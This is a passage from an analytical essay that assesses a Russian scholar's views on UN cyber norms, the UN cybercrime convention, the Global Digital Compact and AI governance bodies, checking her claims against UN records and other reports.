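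To hold Southland legally responsible, Northland must show that the hackers were Southland's own officers, or acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under rule 1.2, the location of the servers may not be enough to show this. Northland must also show that the attack breached an obligation, such as the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs. It may then demand compensation and take countermeasures. If the damage were grave enough to count as an armed attack, Northland could invoke self-defence.

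Even here, nobody has to approve the evidence in advance. The United States, Britain and France hold that a state need not publish its evidence before it responds. A court would ask for much more evidence, but the International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and Southland probably would not.

Russia's outline calls unsubstantiated accusations inadmissible, particularly as grounds for sanctions, and asks states to consult through their competent agencies. It doesn't specify how much proof is enough or who decides. Southland could answer every accusation by calling the evidence insufficient, and then complain that Northland's sanctions violated the treaty. Pavlova and colleagues describe the result as an "unrealistically high bar" that would shield state-backed attackers. Their objection is persuasive as long as the accused state can judge the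 evidence against it. It would be much weaker if the convention set up an independent body of investigators with access to the networks involved.

Russia's partner China has not favored such accountability either. Pavlova and colleagues report that China had a paragraph removed from the OEWG's final report. The paragraph covered states' responsibility for proxies operating from their territory.

Zinovieva doesn't always apply her own standard. She writes, without giving evidence, that most cyberattacks on Russian territory come from the United States, NATO members and Ukraine. She may mean only that the traffic comes from there, but rule 1.2 is a caution against this kind of inference.

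Political attribution has achieved little, however. The Council on Foreign Relations' task force counted more than 50 American indictments of foreign hackers by 2019 but only five arrests. By May 2021 the US Treasury had imposed 311 cyber-related sanctions, 141 of them on Russian targets, but the task force judged that the sanctions had no significant consequences for state-backed hackers.

### Does the United States want norms only for its friends?

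Zinovieva uses the same Council on Foreign Relations report to explain American policy. In *Cyber Diplomacy* she writes that the West has come to see that norms work only among allies. On her reading, the report recommends extending norms only to allies, while the United States uses sanctions and pre-emptive cyber operations against its adversaries. The only rules left for adversaries would be those on the permissible limits of military and political use.

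Zinovieva's reading of the report is partly accurate. One of its headings is "Norms are more useful in binding friends together than in constraining adversaries," and the task force did call for more pressure on adversaries and more disruptive operations. The Record read the report similarly in *US diplomacy must adapt to cyberspace's 'new realities'*, which opened with the claim that Washington must "ditch" its efforts to establish norms.

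But the heading describes what norms have achieved, not whom they should protect. The task force's main evidence is the 2015 agreement in which Presidents Obama and Xi renounced the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The United States was trying to restrain a rival with a norm, and it worked for a while. Intrusions by the Chinese groups that the security company FireEye tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, but by late 2018 American prosecutors were charging Chinese hackers again.

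The report also recommends "limited norms of restraint" on cyber operations. The Living Library's *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace*, which reprints the report's summary, describes these as self-imposed limits on certain kinds of targets. The allies would agree on these limits among themselves, which fits Zinovieva's reading, but adversaries would also benefit from a promise not to attack a type of target.

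Zinovieva is also too quick to treat the report as a guide to official thinking. She identifies Nathaniel Fick, who co-wrote it, as head of the State Department's cyber bureau, but he took that job only after the report came out. The task force also criticised the United States for seldom giving legal justifications for its own operations, and for punishing Russia for espionage of a kind it had previously called legitimate.

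Zinovieva has a stronger case when she criticises the American-led Declaration for the Future of the Internet for having few supporters. The task force also called the Declaration "too exclusive" to balance China and Russia, and noted that Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa had not joined. It found no binding commitments or new policies in the Declaration, which makes it hard to see the document as the rival regime that Zinovieva and Ignatov describe. The text refers only to "some authoritarian governments", although Zinovieva writes that it names Russia and China as opponents of the free internet.

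### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, the only binding treaty to come out of Russia's campaign, obliges its parties to punish offences such as hacking and online fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence. It doesn't restrict what their armed forces and intelligence services may do to other states.

Russia wanted a UN cybercrime convention as an alternative to the Budapest Convention, which members of the Council of Europe and several other countries negotiated in 2001. Zinovieva calls the older treaty an "extraterritorial extension of the right of the strongest". According to the PIR Center, Moscow objected above all to Article 32, which it read as allowing foreign intelligence services into its networks without notice. In fact, the article lets investigators obtain data stored abroad only if the data is public or if someone with lawful authority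 to disclose it consents.

The General Assembly voted in 2019 to begin work on a new treaty, although most Western states opposed it. Russia's 2021 draft covered 23 types of offence, and the final text has about ten categories. Negotiators left out incitement to "subversive" activities and extremism. The PIR Center reports that they did so because Western delegations and NGOs said these terms had no agreed definition and feared that governments would use them against dissent.

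In TASS's *West uses cybercrime as tool of hybrid war against Russia* (2025), Zinovieva says, by contrast, that Western countries cut the list of crimes because they wanted a "free hand" to use cybercrime against Russia. This doesn't fit what they cut, because the treaty covers hacking and interference with computer systems, which such a campaign would need, while the most disputed omissions concern speech. Despite the cuts, she regards the convention's adoption as support for Russia's approach and expects additional protocols to add more crimes.

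The Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that it had 95 signatories by 28 September 2026, after India, Kuwait, Norway and San Marino signed. Pavlova and colleagues had written in May of "slowing momentum" and named India, Germany and Canada among the countries holding back, but all three have since signed.

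Ratification is much slower. The convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. In early September 2026, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the Dutch government's treaty record on Verdragenbank, listed only three: Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three have opted out of the clause that would let other parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Russia has signed the convention but was not listed as having ratified it. Its government was due to send the convention, with reservations, to parliament by the end of 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*.

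Pavlova and colleagues think that Russia won on procedure but lost on most of the substance. The final text largely follows the Budapest Convention, and more countries joined that treaty after the UN talks began. They add that the United States and a few allies have jurisdiction over most of the electronic evidence that police elsewhere need, so the new convention will be of limited use if those countries don't join. The United States is unlikely to sign.

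This verdict on the text is fair, but it understates what Russia gained. Moscow showed that a simple majority in the General Assembly can start treaty negotiations against Western opposition, and that Western governments will then take part. Russian diplomats told the UN in 2023 that they expected the same to happen with ICT security. As of May 2026, they had not proposed a resolution to start those talks. Negotiations on protocols to the cybercrime convention could open in early 2027, and Russia and Egypt have already submitted proposals for new offences.

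## The Global Digital Compact and the governance of AI

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding UN document on digital cooperation, covering internet access, data, online platforms, human rights and artificial intelligence (AI). World leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on development, peace, technology, youth and reform of global institutions. Russia distanced itself from both texts. That autumn Zinovieva set out her objections in *What's Wrong with the Global Digital Compact*, the clearest account of how she applies her views on UN negotiations to AI.

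She had been more open to the idea a year earlier. In late 2023 she edited *Digital Technology and Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Diplomacy*, a Russian report in which she called the planned compact an important initiative. She asked only whether its decisions would be binding and how states would adopt and implement them.

### Who shaped the text

Zinovieva traces the compact to 2018, when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a panel on digital cooperation led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Its 20 members, one of them Russian, served in a personal capacity. The panel recommended a consultation on digital cooperation. Guterres then created the post of technology envoy, and in 2021 he proposed that states agree on a compact. Governments negotiated the text through three drafts.

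Zinovieva considers the UN secretariat's influence the most vulnerable point of the document because it reduced governments' role in the decisions. She quotes Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov, who complained that there had not been "a single plenary round of talks" with all countries present and blamed "Western manipulators".

The history of the AI provisions partly supports her. In October 2023 Guterres set up an advisory body of 39 AI experts. The secretariat chose them, and states had no formal role in the selection, as Zinovieva's 2025 textbook points out. The body's final report, in September 2024, made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel and an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and the compact provided for both. Martirosyan, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, suspects that the experts worked so quickly because they wanted to establish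 their main ideas before governments could quarrel over them.

But Russians did take part in this work. Anna Abramova, who directs the AI centre at Zinovieva's university, sat on the advisory body. According to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Discussion on the Interim report* (2024), the university also discussed the body's interim report with Russian officials and companies seven months before the summit. The procedural complaint is still valid, because an expert's seat does not replace a government's vote. Lavrov's claim of Western control is harder to accept, since Zinovieva's own account gives leading roles to a Chinese businessman and an Indian technology envoy.

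### Her objections to the content

Zinovieva mainly objects that the compact puts companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) on the same level as states. She thinks this favours the West because the digital giants are Western, and because NGOs from developing countries need money and organisational help to take part, which she believes they can get only by supporting a Western agenda. These NGOs' lack of money is a real problem, but it is a reason to pay for them to attend. Shutting out all NGOs would silence the poorer ones too.

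She also objects to the compact's statement that internet governance should remain global and involve governments, business and civil society. She thinks this leaves the United States in charge. A subsidiary of ICANN, the American non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, manages the internet's system of names and addresses under US law. Russia wants to transfer these functions to the UN or its telecommunication agency.

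Zinovieva also complains that the compact ignores "digital neo-colonialism", by which she means that a few large Western companies resist competition, restrict the transfer of technology and make developing countries dependent on them for data and services. The textbook applies the idea to AI: companies with many users collect more data to train their models, and they often pay people in poorer countries low wages to label it.

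Martirosyan's figures show how concentrated the industry is. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two-thirds of the world market for cloud services and data storage, and Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors in late 2024. But the 100 or so companies that account for some 40% of private investment in AI are mostly in the United States and China, so calling the problem "Western" leaves out China. Zinovieva also writes that the compact treats the digital divide only as a matter of connections and skills, although she lists wider participation in the digital economy and fairer handling of data among its aims. The compact may well be too mild on the dominant companies, but by her own description it does address the inequality.

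Her evidence of bias is weaker still. She counts 35 uses of "gender", four of "sovereignty" and one of "intervention", but these are in the Pact for the Future, not the compact. The Pact covers many subjects besides technology, including commitments on women, peace and security, so the counts can't show that the compact neglects sovereignty. Her one count from the compact is evidence against her claim that it overrates companies and NGOs, because she says its principles mention cooperation between governments, business and others only twice.

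### What the 143 states voted for

Zinovieva writes that the General Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes "as 143 states voted in its favor". In fact the Assembly adopted them by consensus, without a vote. The 143 votes were for a motion not to consider an amendment that Russia had proposed at the last minute. Seven states voted against the motion and 15 abstained. Zinovieva correctly names the seven as Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria.

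The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) also describes the vote loosely, counting the 143 as votes against the amendment itself.

The error matters because of her account of the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. She says many of them supported the compact out of solidarity with the Secretary-General and because they could not reject it without rejecting the whole Pact. This may explain why they joined the consensus, but the vote was about a much narrower question. According to the United Nations (2024) summary, Russia's amendment called for non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and for the primacy of talks between governments, the principles she finds missing from the compact.

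African states led the opposition to Russia's amendment. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, told the Assembly that "no one is happy with this pact". The Republic of Congo then proposed the motion against the amendment on behalf of Africa's 54 countries, with Mexico's support, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. Sudan was the only African state to vote with Russia. Some governments may have liked the amendment's principles but feared losing agreement on the whole package. Even so, it is hard to argue that Russia was defending the Global South when the African Group organised the vote against the amendment.

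Russia's official reasons also differed from Zinovieva's. TASS reported that Vershinin had reservations about the two documents, especially over disarmament and NGOs' participation in the work of the UN's human rights office. The second resembles her complaint about NGOs, but neither concerns AI.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Zinovieva approves of several parts of the compact. She calls its recommendation to label AI-made content timely, though she describes the labelling as "mandatory" and the compact is not binding. She welcomes its support for the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies and civil society. She also calls the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI "necessary steps" in governing the digital world, and says Russian experts support them.

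The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

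When states adopted the resolution, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and stressed sovereignty, equity and the full inclusion of poorer states. Denmark spoke for the European Union and stressed the panel's scientific independence and the participation of non-state groups in the Dialogue. Both statements are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's statement shows that Zinovieva is right about what many developing countries care about, though they pursued it within the consensus.

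Zinovieva mentions without complaint that the Dialogue is open to "all stakeholders", although she criticises such formats elsewhere in the article. Her positions are compatible if she objects only to companies and NGOs making decisions, since the Dialogue is a forum for discussion.

### Her alternative

Zinovieva wants governments to work out the rules for AI at the UN and to give more weight to the interests of the Global South. She argues that the UN, as a "universal intergovernmental organization", can produce fair rules for everyone. She doesn't specify how it should do so or what the rules should contain.

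The textbook goes further on procedure, though it doesn't credit individual chapters, so its arguments may not all be hers. Its chapter on reforming internet governance accepts that states can no longer govern the internet alone and need to involve business and NGOs. It proposes a "limited" form of cooperation in which everyone can be heard but only states make legally binding decisions, because states answer to their citizens and have the means to carry agreements out. Its models are the UN's working group on internet governance and the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined the mine treaty, which makes it an awkward model for a book on Russia's interests.

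The textbook's section on AI recommends the OEWG as the place to discuss the security of AI, on the grounds that AI is a form of ICT and new bodies might duplicate existing work. Three of Zinovieva's colleagues, including Abramova, had already reported this as Russia's position in the 2023 report, and the textbook reuses much of their wording. Zinovieva draws no explicit lesson for AI from the history of the GGE or the OEWG, and her article on the compact mentions neither group.

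It is reasonable to infer that she prefers an all-states forum for AI for the same reasons as for ICT security. The advice would presumably now apply to the OEWG's successor, the Global Mechanism. Martirosyan suggests another motive for keeping AI there. She says a separate AI track may be an attempt to split up the ICT negotiations and take politically sensitive questions out of the main debate.

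Russia's position on new institutions has become slightly less rigid, if the two books report it accurately. In 2023 it considered supranational bodies to oversee AI inadmissible, but by 2025 it allowed for an exception if someone could make an exhaustive and convincing case for them. Yet the textbook also calls on states to identify areas of AI that need "supranational regulation", without saying who would enforce it.

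### Russia's record on AI at the UN

A preference for talks between governments doesn't fully explain Russia's conduct. The table draws on the textbook, Martirosyan, UN records and Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

| Date | Text | Result | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US resolution on safe AI for development | Consensus | Joined, did not co-sponsor |
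| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on helping states build AI capacity | Adopted | Co-sponsored |
| September 2024 | Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact | Consensus | Distanced itself |
| August 2025 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Consensus | Did not force a vote |
| November 2025 | Military AI (First Committee) | 166 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against |
| November 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems (First Committee) | 115 for, 8 against, 44 abstaining | Against |

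The resolution on military AI called for a three-day meeting in 2026 where UN member states would exchange views. Zinovieva recommends a similar method, discussion among governments at the UN, but Russia opposed the resolution, along with the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

According to Martirosyan, Russia explained in 2024 that it objected to a similar text because it feared damage to the work of a separate group of government experts on autonomous weapons, and because it rejected both the criteria for "responsible use" of military AI and the references to regional initiatives. So Russia was again objecting to the choice of forum and to whose vocabulary was used. Zinovieva's article doesn't discuss military AI, and the votes don't refute her view, but they do show that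 the principle that governments should decide at the UN is a poor predictor of how Russia will vote.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Russia sent a delegation. Its themes included the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, safety, and human rights. The MGIMO AI Centre reported that Abramova welcomed the UN's involvement and hoped for fair representation of countries in its AI bodies. Elina Sidorenko, a MGIMO professor in the Russian delegation, told RAPSI that Russia had emphasised open scientific models, technological sovereignty, legal certainty and practical uses such as a digital model of Moscow for running city services. She also warned that AI could cut the time needed to prepare a cyberattack from weeks or months to hours or even minutes. Russia's use of the Dialogue supports the favourable view Zinovieva took of it in 2024, even though Russia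 would not endorse the document that led to it.

Russian officials also want international law to regulate AI. In November 2026 Ernest Chernukhin, deputy director of the foreign ministry's department for international information security, called for such regulation, including protection from deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. Vesti, a Russian state news site, reported that he gave deepfakes of Lavrov as an example and said no such regulation existed yet. His position applies Russia's preference for binding rules to AI, along with its view that harmful content is a security threat. A treaty on deepfakes would have to distinguish forgery from political satire.

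In September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI with China, outside the UN, and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Zinovieva has valued direct contacts between Moscow and Washington on cyberattacks, and the same reasoning applies to AI accidents, though she could object that the US-China talks leave out Russia and everyone else. A UN agreement on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States and China, where most of the largest developers are based.

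### Should companies have a say?

Private companies build most of the leading AI models. They know how they trained and tested their models, and they can change a model long before diplomats agree on a text. Governments that write rules without these companies risk setting requirements that are technically impossible to meet or easy to evade.

The labelling that Zinovieva supports depends on developers to mark what their systems produce and on platforms to keep the marks visible. Her 2023 report says that seven American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that July to develop technical means for such labelling. A ban on deepfakes would also need developers and platforms to cooperate.

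Russia already relies on companies in this way. Its largest technology firms drew up a national code of ethics for AI, which 335 Russian and 50 foreign organisations had joined by December 2024, according to the textbook. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab asked the OEWG to prepare principles for the use of AI in cybersecurity. The textbook cites both examples with approval.

In Russia, however, the government directly or indirectly manages Sber, Yandex and VK, according to Ignatov and Kerimi's *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty* (2025), which names the three companies as leading developers of language models. Ignatov also contributed to Zinovieva's textbook, but he is more critical here. He and Kerimi expect further state control over AI and less room for independent developers. They also find that Russia consistently rejects formats in which states and non-state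 groups work together. Moscow would lose little by excluding companies from UN talks if its delegation can already speak for the main Russian ones, whereas Washington has no such control over its developers.

Companies still shouldn't vote on international rules, because they have a commercial interest in weak ones, and Zinovieva is right that the richest would be the best represented. The textbook's formula, in which states listen to companies but make the decisions themselves, deals with most of this danger. It is also closer to what the UN has set up than her article suggests. The panel's experts can't prescribe policy, and companies can speak in the Global Dialogue but can't bind governments.
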